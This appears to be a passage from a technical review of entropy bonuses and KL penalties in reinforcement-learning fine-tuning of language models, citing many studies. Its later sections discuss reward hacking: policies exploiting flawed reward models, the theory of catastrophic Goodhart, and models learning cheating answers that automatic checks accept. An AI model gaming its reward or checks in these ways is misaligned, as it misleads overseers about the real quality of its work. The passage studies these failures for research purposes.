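Jiang and colleagues examined the token probabilities of the model whose entropy had exploded, using a question from AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest. Before training, the model put most of its probability for the first token on a few sensible words. After 40 steps with the bonus, the distribution was nearly uniform over the whole vocabulary, the rest of the output was mostly meaningless, and entropy was high at almost every position. With the smaller coefficient of 0.001, entropy didn't explode, but it still fell early in training, much as it did with no bonus. Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was 44.5% with this smaller bonus and 44.2% without it, so it seems to have made little difference.

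The right coefficient for an entropy bonus also depends on the data. In the *Magistral* runs with a 3-billion-parameter model, the same coefficient was too low for mathematics and too high for mathematics plus code. Mistral lists the bonus among its unsuccessful approaches. The report doesn't establish why the datasets differed, but we would expect this result if the data changes how strongly the task pushes the model towards certainty, but not how strongly the bonus pushes it away.

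Verma argues that no fixed bonus stays stable, because the task's pressure also changes during a run, so a bonus that balances it early may be too weak or too strong later. The book is a practitioner's record of small-budget work, and its evidence is weak. It gives no coefficients for the two runs with a bonus, and its two summary tables show different results for the smaller bonus. In one, the collapse returned, and in the other, there was a slower explosion. The argument about changing pressure is plausible, but two runs with one small model can't show that no stable setting exists.

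Huang and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model under different limits on answer length, with and without an entropy bonus. One task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. With a limit of 32 tokens, bonus coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 improved accuracy, while 0.01 lowered it by 30 points. With a limit of 512 tokens, even 0.0001 no longer helped. At that length, the model solved 64.1% of the problems without a bonus and none with a coefficient of 0.01.

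The crossover came much later on MATH, a set of competition problems, where a mild bonus still helped at a limit of 512 tokens and every coefficient did harm from 4,096 tokens upwards. So the length at which an entropy bonus becomes harmful is not universal. The benefit may also have shrunk partly because the model without a bonus improved as the limit rose, which left less to gain, but that can't explain a fall to zero.

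The most mixed result comes from *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models to write specifications for existing programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker that proves whether code meets its specification. They rewarded specifications at least as strong as a reference specification, and compared training with an entropy bonus (coefficient 0.02), a KL penalty (0.01), both, and neither. With one attempt per program, the versions performed about equally until training with the bonus became unstable and crashed.

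The bonus helped when the models had many attempts. Reinforcement learning without it could not beat the best that the starting model managed in 16 attempts, but adding it raised the share of programs solved at least once in 128 attempts above the starting model's. Because the bonus had fixed the failure it was meant to fix, Yan and colleagues kept it, along with the KL penalty, in their main recipe.

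The bonus also made the model more likely to keep writing after the program was complete. About 1% of the starting model's outputs did this, compared with about 80% under reinforcement learning with the bonus. The extra text presumably had little effect on the task reward, so the model could increase entropy there without losing much reward. Yan and colleagues read this as a sign that maximizing entropy can encourage needless tokens instead of useful exploration.

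### Restricting the bonus and giving it a target

If the huge number of nonsense tokens causes the trouble, one fix is to leave them out of the bonus. Huang and colleagues compute entropy only over a "trust region" of plausible tokens, which is either the two highest-scoring tokens or the smallest set that holds 99% of the probability. Within that set, the calculation resembles the ten-action column of the table above. With two tokens, the bonus can at most push the model towards giving them equal probability. Both versions used a coefficient of 0.001. Huang and colleagues report that the method beat both the ordinary bonus and training without a bonus on MATH, Countdown and a task based on human preferences. One weakness is that the set comes from the model being trained, so nothing outside the model guarantees that the set stays sensible.

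Jiang and colleagues combine three changes in a method called SIREN:

- The bonus counts only a small set of likely tokens, as in the 99% version above.
- It applies only at the positions in each answer where entropy is highest. These tend to be words that steer the argument, such as "To" or "Then", while most other tokens fill out a sentence whose direction is already settled.
- Training no longer maximizes entropy. It minimizes $(\bar{H}-H_a)^2$, where $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy at the selected positions and $H_a$ is the value of that average at the start of training. Entropy above the target now costs as much as entropy below it.

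The target mattered most. Without it, but with both restrictions kept, entropy rose too far even with a coefficient of 0.0001, and average accuracy fell from 46.1% to 30.6%, far below the 44.2% reached with no entropy control. With the target alone, accuracy was 43.6%. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, succeeded with a restricted bonus that had no target. The two groups used different models, training algorithms and restrictions, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

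SIREN's gains are also smaller than they may look. With majority voting over many samples, it averaged 54.6% over the five benchmarks, against 49.8% for the best competing method. Much of that lead came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, where SIREN was 6.6 or 6.7 points ahead. Each contest set has 30 questions, so SIREN's lead was two questions in each.

### Changing the update instead of the objective

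Other remedies drop the entropy bonus. Many RLVR algorithms clip their updates, so they stop rewarding a rise in a token's probability once it has grown by some fraction, typically 20%, since the answers were sampled. This limit barely affects a token at 90%, but a token at 1% can only reach 1.2% before the clip takes effect, so promising but rare choices grow slowly. One remedy is to raise the upper limit to 28%, which lets the rare token reach 1.28%, and the effect compounds over many updates.

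The higher limit worked on both of Mistral's datasets. According to *Magistral*, it kept entropy up on mathematics and let it come down on mathematics plus code. Mistral adjusted the limit by hand between 26% and 28% to keep entropy steady for the larger Magistral Medium, and used 30% for Magistral Small because that model started with much lower entropy. Mistral also found that telling the model in the system prompt to "be as casual and as long as you want" raised its entropy without any change to training.

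The higher limit was less reliable elsewhere. In Verma's search agent, it only delayed the collapse. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite problem in a model with 8 billion parameters, where the higher limit prevented a collapse but made entropy spike between steps 10 and 80. After step 100, entropy was still high and erratic, and accuracy had stopped improving. Lowering the limit from 26% to 24% reduced accuracy on AIME 2024 from 40.6% to 34.2%, and lowering it to 20% reduced accuracy to 32.3%.

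Wu and colleagues traced most of the growth in entropy to answers with a negative advantage. When training makes such an answer less likely, much of its probability may move to untested choices. They therefore compared each answer's reward with a quantile of the group's rewards instead of the average. With $K = 0.4$, this baseline is 0 when at most 60% of the group's answers are correct, and 1 when more are. Training then only reinforces right answers on the harder questions, where wrong ones have zero advantage, and only discourages wrong answers on the easier questions. With a tuned $K$, about 80% of all answers had no effect on the update. Accuracy on single attempts improved across several models, while the share of questions solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed about the same. They also proved that, of all baselines between 0 and 1, theirs gives the smallest rise in entropy on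 hard questions and the largest on easy ones. The proof covers one small step of a simplified model, so it doesn't guarantee the same result over a whole run.

Clip-Cov eventually stabilized Verma's agent. It finds tokens that are both unusually likely and unusually well rewarded, and blocks the update on a tiny fraction of them, because reinforcing such tokens narrows the policy fastest. Verma set that fraction at 0.02% and turned the entropy bonus off. Entropy then stabilized, drifting from 0.73 down to about 0.64. The accuracy results are much less certain. The best score was 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions, but a later test on 500 gave 44.0%. When Jiang and colleagues ran Clip-Cov on mathematics, it averaged 43.0%, slightly below training with no entropy control.

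### Token entropy and variety of solutions

Steadier entropy doesn't reliably bring better results, partly because entropy per token is a poor measure of the variety people usually want, which is in ways of solving a problem. For example, one model might choose between two proof methods with its first word, at 50–50, and then write out the chosen proof with no further uncertainty. Over 1,000 tokens, its average entropy would be 0.0007. A second model might always use the same method but have a 90–10 choice between two synonyms at every token. Its average entropy would be 0.325, more than 400 times that of the first model.

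An entropy bonus rewards the second kind of variety at least as readily as the first, and a text has many more places where the second kind can occur. This may have happened in the run that Wu and colleagues studied. At step 20, the tokens with the highest entropy included words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often introduce a change of approach. By steps 80 to 200, they were mostly formulaic words such as "so" and "let". Entropy was still high, but the model seemed to be varying the details of a fixed template. This evidence is indirect, because the same word can begin different reasoning steps.

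Counting new solutions measures variety more directly than token entropy does. Yan and colleagues checked whether 128 attempts at a program included a meaningful specification that appeared neither in the training data nor in 128 attempts by the starting model. Their main model, trained with the entropy bonus and the KL penalty, produced one for about 8% of programs. A variant trained without the reward for merely passing the checker did so for more than 17%, a gain in variety that could not have been fully seen from token entropy. KL penalties can also reduce the variety of solutions, by a different mechanism.

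### When less entropy helps

An entropy penalty, the opposite of an entropy bonus, can be useful in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from worked solutions instead of its own attempts. *Entropy Regularization* (Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) uses one in this setting. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the solution shown, so it doesn't depend on how the rest of the probability is distributed.

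They illustrate this with a question that has two correct answers and one wrong one. Model A gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so it is never wrong. Model B gives them 5/8, 1/8 and 1/4, so it is wrong a quarter of the time. If the training data shows the first correct answer, B has the lower cross-entropy loss, at 0.47 against 0.69. B's entropy is also higher, at 0.90 against 0.69, so adding an entropy penalty with a coefficient above about 1.08 gives A the lower total loss.

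The penalty helped in all three of their experiments:

| Task and model size | No penalty | Best result with penalty | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K school mathematics, 1.5 billion parameters | 49.1% | 58.2% | 8 |
| MBPP basic Python problems, 1.5 billion | 52.7% | 57.1% | 1 |
| MATH competition problems, 7 billion | 42.0% | 47.2% | 4 |

These are averages over three to five training runs. On the Python problems, a coefficient of 6 removed most of the gain, so too strong a penalty also reduces accuracy. The main tests always took the model's most likely next token, so the improvement didn't come simply from less random sampling. Dhanakshirur and colleagues also tested removing the reasoning from the training solutions, leaving only the final answers. The gains largely disappeared, as one would expect if the penalty helps when there are many routes to a correct answer and the training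 data contains only one.

This is consistent with using an entropy bonus in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts and has to try different things to find out what works, so too much certainty is a problem. Fine-tuning on correct solutions already shows the model what works, and the problem there is probability left on wrong answers.

These experiments may also overstate the penalty's benefit because of the model they started from. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 47.2% on MATH at best, while the much smaller model that Huang and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning and no bonus reached 57.0%. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that fine-tuning on these solutions may have weakened the larger model, and that the penalty recovered part of the loss. Dhanakshirur and colleagues also measured accuracy only on single answers,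 so their results don't show whether the penalty would still help a model that gets many attempts, the setting in which the Dafny models gained from the opposite term.

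## KL penalties and the solutions they select

Unlike an entropy bonus, a KL penalty discourages nonsense, because the reference policy gives nonsense very little probability. Up to a constant, an entropy bonus is a KL penalty whose reference policy gives every token equal probability.

Engineers add the KL penalty to RLHF partly to keep text coherent and varied. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that a policy trained on reward alone does best by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on a few texts that tie. This would be true even if the reward model were perfect. Engineers also use the penalty to limit exploitation of a flawed reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains that they hope a policy close to the reference policy will write text on which the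 reward model's errors are small.

### The best policy under a penalty

Suppose the reference policy gives answer $i$ a probability of $q_i$, the answer earns a reward of $r_i$, and the penalty has coefficient $\beta$. The policy in training then maximizes

$$\sum_i p_i r_i - \beta\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

By the same reasoning as for the entropy bonus, $r_i - \beta(\log(p_i/q_i)+1)$ must be the same for every answer at the maximum. Solving for $p_i$ gives

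$$p^*_i = \frac{q_i\,e^{r_i/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j q_j\,e^{r_j/\beta}$$

To get the best policy, multiply each reference probability by $e^{r_i/\beta}$ and rescale so the probabilities sum to 1. This policy stays near the reference policy when $\beta$ is large and concentrates on the highest rewards when $\beta$ is small.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result by rewriting the objective as $\beta\log Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy being trained, so maximizing the penalized reward is the same as moving the policy as close as possible to the target distribution $p^*$.

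Korbak and colleagues read this formula as Bayesian inference. The reference policy is the prior, $e^{r_i/\beta}$ is the evidence supplied by the reward, and the target is the posterior. For example, if the only requirement is that a chatbot never swears, the posterior is the reference policy with every text that contains swearing removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. They argue that this reading separates choosing the wrong target from failing to reach the right one, but concede that it gives little help with choosing $\beta$.

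### Equal and unequal rewards

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examined whether the target itself contains any variety. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes $Z$:

$$\log\frac{p^*_1}{p^*_2} = \log\frac{q_1}{q_2} + \frac{r_1-r_2}{\beta}$$

If two answers earn the same reward, the last term is zero, so their ratio stays what it was under the reference policy at every value of $\beta$. This is the usual situation in RLVR, where every correct answer earns 1. Suppose the reference policy gives a common correct answer 30% of its probability, a rare correct answer 2%, and wrong answers the rest:

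| Penalty coefficient β | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 30% | 2% | 68% |
| 1 | 52.6% | 3.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.2 | 92.4% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.05 | 93.75% | 6.25% | almost 0% |

In every row, the common answer is 15 times as likely as the rare one. An engineer can't get more of the rare answer by changing $\beta$.

When $\beta$ is small, a small difference in reward becomes a very large difference in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy and have rewards 0.1 apart. With $\beta = 0.001$, a common value, the higher-reward answer becomes $e^{100}$ (about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$) times as likely as the other. A reward model could easily score two good essays 0.1 apart for no good reason.

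In another of their examples, the more familiar answer has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference policy, while the less familiar one has a higher reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely under the target distribution when $\beta = 0.25/1.90$, or about 0.132, and lowering $\beta$ shifts probability towards the better answer. At $\beta = 0.15$, the familiar answer is 1.3 times as likely as the other. At 0.10 the better answer is 1.8 times as likely, and at 0.01 it is about 11 billion times as likely. Their probabilities are within a factor of two of each other only when $\beta$ is between about 0.10 and 0.21. No single coefficient could balance the answers to many questions, each with its own rewards and reference probabilities.

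A common suggestion is to reverse the order of the two policies in the penalty. The usual order, with the policy in training first, is known as reverse KL, and the opposite order as forward KL. Textbooks often describe reverse KL as settling on one peak of a distribution and forward KL as covering all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this intuition holds when a simple distribution, such as a single bell curve, has to approximate a complicated one, but not necessarily for a flexible model. Adding a forward KL penalty to a reward gives a different target, $\beta q_i/(\Lambda - r_i)$, where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with equal rewards keep their reference ratio here too. (Some training code may penalize forward KL by accident, because of how it estimates the penalty.)

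### Changing the rewards to keep variety

GX-Chen and colleagues' repair, called MARA, changes the rewards of good answers to cancel the reference policy's preferences among them. It picks a threshold for a good answer and uses as an anchor, $z$, the good answer in the batch that the reference policy finds most likely. Every other good answer $y$ then receives the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\big[\log q(z) - \log q(y)\big]$$

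Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives $q(y)e^{\bar r(y)/\beta} = q(z)e^{r(z)/\beta}$, which is the same for every good answer. In the table above, with $\beta = 0.05$, the rare correct answer would receive a reward of 1.135 instead of 1, and the target would give both correct answers equal probability.

The first test of this used a deliberately simple task, in which a 3-billion-parameter language model had to output either 1 or 2 and earned full reward for both. With the ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred. With MARA, many runs gave both answers about equally often and followed the required format just as well.

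The gains on realistic tasks were smaller. For creative questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model was trained against one reward model and scored with another. The scores from the second reward model were 1.28 to 1.32 for two standard methods, 1.45 for MARA with reverse KL and 1.60 for MARA with forward KL, with standard errors of about 0.1. Answers fell into an average of 3.9 to 4.0 distinct kinds for the standard methods, 4.1 for MARA with reverse KL and 4.6 with forward KL. A measure of variety in meaning didn't improve and stayed slightly below the untrained model's.

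They also trained chemical language models, which write out molecules as text, to propose drug candidates that bind well and are practical to make. MARA raised the number of unique molecules scoring at least 0.80 from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on another. But broader measures of chemical diversity stayed roughly the same, so most of the extra molecules seem to have been variations on familiar structures.

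MARA also removes some of the penalty's protection. Among answers above the threshold, the reference policy no longer affects the target probabilities, so a strange text that the reward model scores too highly gets as much probability in the target as a good one.

### Full support does not mean variety

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, appear to prove the opposite of GX-Chen and colleagues' claim. They train one model to insert subtle errors into mathematical reasoning and another to catch them, and they add a KL penalty and an entropy bonus to both. They need the first model to keep producing varied errors. They note in their proof that if the reference policy gives every action some probability, so does $p^*$, because $e^{r/\beta}$ is always positive. They conclude from this property, called full support, that the penalty rules out mode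 collapse.

The algebra is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. In the example with a reward gap of 0.1 and $\beta = 0.001$, the worse answer is still in the policy's support, but its probability is about $e^{-100}$, so it would almost certainly never be sampled in practice. An unpenalized policy also has full support, because language models turn finite scores into probabilities with an exponential. In exact arithmetic, every token therefore has some probability even after a total collapse. A useful guarantee would have to specify how much probability each good answer keeps. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-valued actions as the coefficient approaches zero.

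### Collapse on the way to the target

GX-Chen and colleagues' formula doesn't fully explain their own experiment with 1 and 2 either, because most runs stopped producing one of the answers. Both answers earned the same reward, so the target kept the starting model's ratio between them. If the starting model had produced 1 four times as often as 2, for example, a perfectly trained policy would still have produced 2 a fifth of the time.

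Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the path of training. It starts from the effect described earlier, in which the likelier of two correct answers gains faster. For two outcomes $i$ and $j$ with advantages $a_i$ and $a_j$, they show that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

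Being ahead therefore makes the more likely answer gain probability even faster. In the earlier example, the two correct answers start at 30% and 20%. If training follows the exact gradient and we treat the wrong answers as one outcome, the ratio between the correct answers rises from 1.5 to nearly 5 by the time wrong answers fall to 1%. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the expected-reward objective itself causes collapse, and that a KL penalty "merely opposes this pressure".

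Their claim that collapse is inevitable goes too far if it includes training with a penalty. Exact gradient training on the combined objective should eventually reach $p^*$, which restores the two correct answers to their original ratio. But the penalty's pull toward that ratio is weak at the usual coefficients. If a policy cuts an answer from 2% to one in a million and redistributes its probability to the others in proportion, the reverse KL divergence is only 0.02. At $\beta = 0.001$, the penalty is therefore 0.00002, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Real training also relies on samples, so an answer that never appears in a group of 16 can't directly receive any reward. GX-Chen and colleagues describe the policy training should eventually reach, while Sinha and colleagues describe what can happen before then, and a small penalty does little about either.

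The problem can be worse when a model can't represent the ideal target, a case *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers. Suppose the model can either be varied, with 99% valid answers and a KL divergence of 1 from the reference policy, or narrow, with 100% valid answers and a divergence of 5. The varied policy scores higher at $\beta = 0.01$ (0.98 versus 0.95), but the narrow one scores higher at $\beta = 0.001$ (0.995 versus 0.989).

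A low penalty therefore doesn't show that a policy has kept its variety. The penalty measures reverse KL divergence, which is much less sensitive to dropped answers than forward KL. In the example of the 2% answer, reverse KL is 0.02 and forward KL is 0.18. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both during training and found that raising $\beta$ sharply reduced reverse KL, while forward KL fell far more slowly.

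Sinha and colleagues' remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by how often that outcome appears in the group of samples. In theory, the policy then settles at probabilities proportional to reward. They tested this on problems that each have a known set of valid answers, and measured the share of the set that the trained model found. Both methods in the table used a KL penalty:

| Task | Standard training | With inverse scaling |
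|---|---|---|
| Inferring causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Reconstructing 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Inferring Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are much larger than MARA's, but they depend on the settings. On the causal task, the share ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% as Sinha and colleagues varied the group size and a cap on the scaling. The headline result is the best of the fifteen combinations. The method also requires a way to decide whether two outputs count as the same outcome, which is easy for a graph but hard for an essay.

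Sinha and colleagues' chemistry results are harder to interpret. They report that their method found 1,478 high-scoring molecules on a task where the standard method, REINVENT, found 1. GX-Chen and colleagues used the same task, and in their tests REINVENT found 5,433 molecules above the same threshold. Different evaluation budgets don't seem to explain this, because REINVENT found its first 100 molecules within about 1,400 evaluations in GX-Chen and colleagues' tests, but failed to find 100 in 5,000 evaluations in Sinha and colleagues' tests.

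### Exploiting a flawed reward

The penalty's other job is to stop a policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made such exploitation measurable by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. They used its judgements to train smaller proxy reward models, then trained policies against the proxies. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose and later fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

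$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the setup. The score peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and going further makes the answers worse by the gold standard.

When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, it didn't improve the gold score reached at any given KL divergence. It only made training settle sooner, much like stopping early. The proxy score at a given divergence was higher with the penalty, so the gap between proxy and gold scores grew. They warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings.

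*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result with newer models. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a 14-billion-parameter judge, with KL penalty coefficients from 0 to 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at every coefficient.

The results in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) are more favourable. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with a KL penalty won 52.8% of comparisons against reference answers, up from 26.3% before reinforcement learning. That improvement reflects all of the training, so it doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. A penalty on large gradients did consistently better than the KL penalty, especially when the reward model was weak.

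Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train the policy directly on human comparisons, using a loss derived from the KL-regularized optimum. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula fits these methods too. A correction for answer length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

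Even if a penalty works only by limiting how far the policy moves, engineers still have to choose that limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how it should depend on the amount of preference data. In their model, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. A limit much above $\log M$ brings no further real gain and risks over-optimization. The formula fitted their experiments well, with up to 300,000 comparisons. It also implies that preference data has steeply diminishing returns. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about a quarter.

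If an automatic check gives full reward to both correct answers and answers that cheat, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps the reference policy's ratio of cheating to correct answers. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty reduced the share of cheating answers. Raising the penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 0.3 removed that reduction, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. In other conditions, training raised the cheating share to 100%, so a penalty that preserved the original mix could have helped.

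### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues model the reward as true quality plus an error, and show that whether a KL penalty can work even in principle depends on how often the error is extreme. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, the chance of exceeding a value shrinks at least exponentially as the value grows. In a heavy-tailed one it shrinks more slowly, so huge errors are rare but not negligible.

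To exploit a rare error, a policy has to produce it more often than the reference policy does. If the reference policy produces it with probability $q$ and the trained policy with a much larger but still small probability $\alpha$, the KL divergence is roughly $\alpha\log(\alpha/q)$. Suppose the policy raises its average reward by 10 in this way. The table compares a heavy tail, where the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^2$, with a light tail, where it is $e^{-x}$:

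| Size of error exploited | How often the policy must produce it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

When the reward error is heavy-tailed, the policy can get the same extra reward at an ever smaller KL divergence by exploiting larger and rarer errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies then reach an arbitrarily high average reward with near-zero KL divergence and no more true quality than the reference policy. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens.

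They then tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on random tokens, and the larger one also on text from a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for inputs that the larger model scored unusually highly. Using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 while producing a KL divergence of 13.35, far too small a gain to make exploiting it worthwhile.

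This is reassuring about catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, but less so about ordinary over-optimization. The favourable theorem assumes that errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice. Gao and colleagues' policies also got worse without any sign of an infinite reward. A bounded reward, such as the 0 or 1 of an automatic check, rules out the catastrophic case, but a policy can still learn to exploit flaws in the reward.

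### Reference policies that are too certain or too uncertain

A KL penalty works well only if its reference policy is good. In robotics, researchers often train the reference policy to imitate an expert's demonstrations. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that such policies can become most certain in situations where they had the least training data. The policies they studied output a mean action and a variance. The variance should grow away from the demonstrated situations, but in neural networks it collapsed to nearly zero.

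The penalty includes the term

$$\frac{(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean action of the policy in training, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0^2$ are the reference policy's mean and variance. If $\sigma_0$ falls from 0.1 to 0.001, this term and its gradient become 10,000 times as large. The robot then gets an overwhelming push towards a bad guess, in exactly the situations where it most needs to learn something new. Putting a floor under the variance stops the explosion but keeps the pull towards the bad guess. Rudner and colleagues replaced the neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data, and the robots learned much better on walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

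A reference policy can also be too uncertain to restrain the policy being trained. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, consider a reference policy that predicts what a trusted person would do. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor must assign some probability to actions the person would never take, so the penalty for those actions may be small. They argue that a KL limit therefore becomes unreliable for a sufficiently advanced agent, though today's systems are too weak to show the exact failure. Making predictors better calibrated, as Rudner and colleagues did, wouldn't solve this problem, because the uncertainty is justified.

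### Where the penalty helps

A temporary KL penalty can slow a collapse even if it can't prevent one. *RETOOLSQL* (Kakkar, Dhir et al., 2026) trained models to answer questions by writing database queries. In one comparison with a small model, the KL coefficient $\beta$ was 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 until step 80, and zero after that. Entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.20 with this schedule, and to 0.10 without any penalty. The unpenalized run collapsed within 40 steps and its accuracy stalled, while the penalized run kept improving past step 100 and finished 2.1 percentage points higher. This is only one comparison, but it fits the idea that the penalty mainly affects the path of training, since the final objective didn't include a penalty.

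The penalty has also preserved good behaviour during narrow fine-tuning. In 2025, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give harmful medical advice and tried to stop the harmfulness from spreading to other subjects. Adding about 300 examples of helpful and harmless answers to the training data prevented the spread only when they weighted the examples so heavily that the model learned the medical task less well. A KL penalty computed on the same examples, with the original model as the reference policy, gave a better trade-off between preventing the spread and learning the task than this and several more elaborate methods.

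One likely reason is that ordinary training on an example teaches the model one answer, while the penalty constrains its whole distribution over answers. The example answers also came from outside the model, and some weren't very good, which may have made simple mixing look worse than it would with better data. The setting suits a KL penalty unusually well because the original model already behaved as the researchers wanted on those subjects. Even so, no method fully avoided the trade-off between learning the new task and preserving the old behaviour.

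## When the code optimizes a different penalty from the one written

The formulas for the best policy under a KL penalty assume that training follows the penalty's true gradient. Code for training language models often uses a different gradient, because nobody can compute the penalty exactly. The KL divergence between two policies is a sum over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token answers. So engineers estimate the divergence from answers the policy has just generated. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) points out that the simplest estimate varies a lot between samples and can be negative, although the true KL divergence never is.

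### Two estimators and two placements

Suppose the policy samples a token to which it gives probability $p$ and the reference policy gives probability $q$. With $\rho = q/p$, the two most common estimates of the KL divergence are

$$K1 = -\log\rho, \qquad K3 = \rho - 1 - \log\rho$$

Over tokens sampled from the policy, $\rho$ averages 1, so the extra $\rho - 1$ in K3 averages zero. Both estimates are therefore unbiased, or right on average. K3 is never negative and usually varies less. A third estimate, K2, is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log\rho)^2$ and is slightly biased. The names come from Schulman's (2020) blog post on measuring the divergence from samples, *Approximating KL Divergence*. For a whole answer, the code adds up the estimates for its tokens.

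An engineer can put the estimate in the reward or in the loss. In the reward, the code subtracts $\beta$ times the estimate as a plain number, so training makes answers with a large estimate less likely. InstructGPT did this with K1. In the loss, the code adds the estimate as a formula that the software differentiates. GRPO, a DeepSeek method widely used for RLVR, does this with K3.

### A one-token example

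Changing the policy's parameters affects the average of an estimate $k$ in two ways. It changes the number computed for each sample, and it changes how often each sample occurs. The gradient has a part for each:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[k] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla\log p]$$

An unbiased estimate $k$ of the penalty can still give a biased gradient. When $k$ is in the loss, its expected gradient is only $\mathbb{E}[\nabla k]$, because the software differentiates $k$ on the samples it already has and ignores how the parameters affected the sampling. When $k$ is in the reward, the expected gradient is only $\mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla\log p]$.

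Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B. The policy gives A a probability of 0.8, and the reference policy gives it 0.5. The policy's only parameter is its logit, the score it converts into the probability of A. Raising the logit changes $\log p$ at a rate of 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B. The true KL divergence is 0.193, and its gradient is 0.222. Because the gradient is positive, training on the penalty lowers the logit and moves the policy back towards the reference.

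| Estimator | Average value | Average gradient in the loss | Average gradient in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.222 |
| K2 | 0.172 | 0.222 | −0.049 |
| K3 | 0.193 | 0.300 | −0.078 |

With K1 in the loss, the reference probability is a constant and drops out of the gradient. The penalty's expected gradient is $0.8\times0.2 + 0.2\times(-0.8) = 0$, so on average it does not move the policy toward the reference and only adds noise.

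With K3 in the reward, the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference. K3 is 0.095 for A and 0.584 for B, so training makes B rarer, even though the policy already gives B less probability than the reference does. The push gets stronger as the policy moves further from the reference, with a gradient of −0.003 when the probability of A is 0.6 and −0.44 when it is 0.99.

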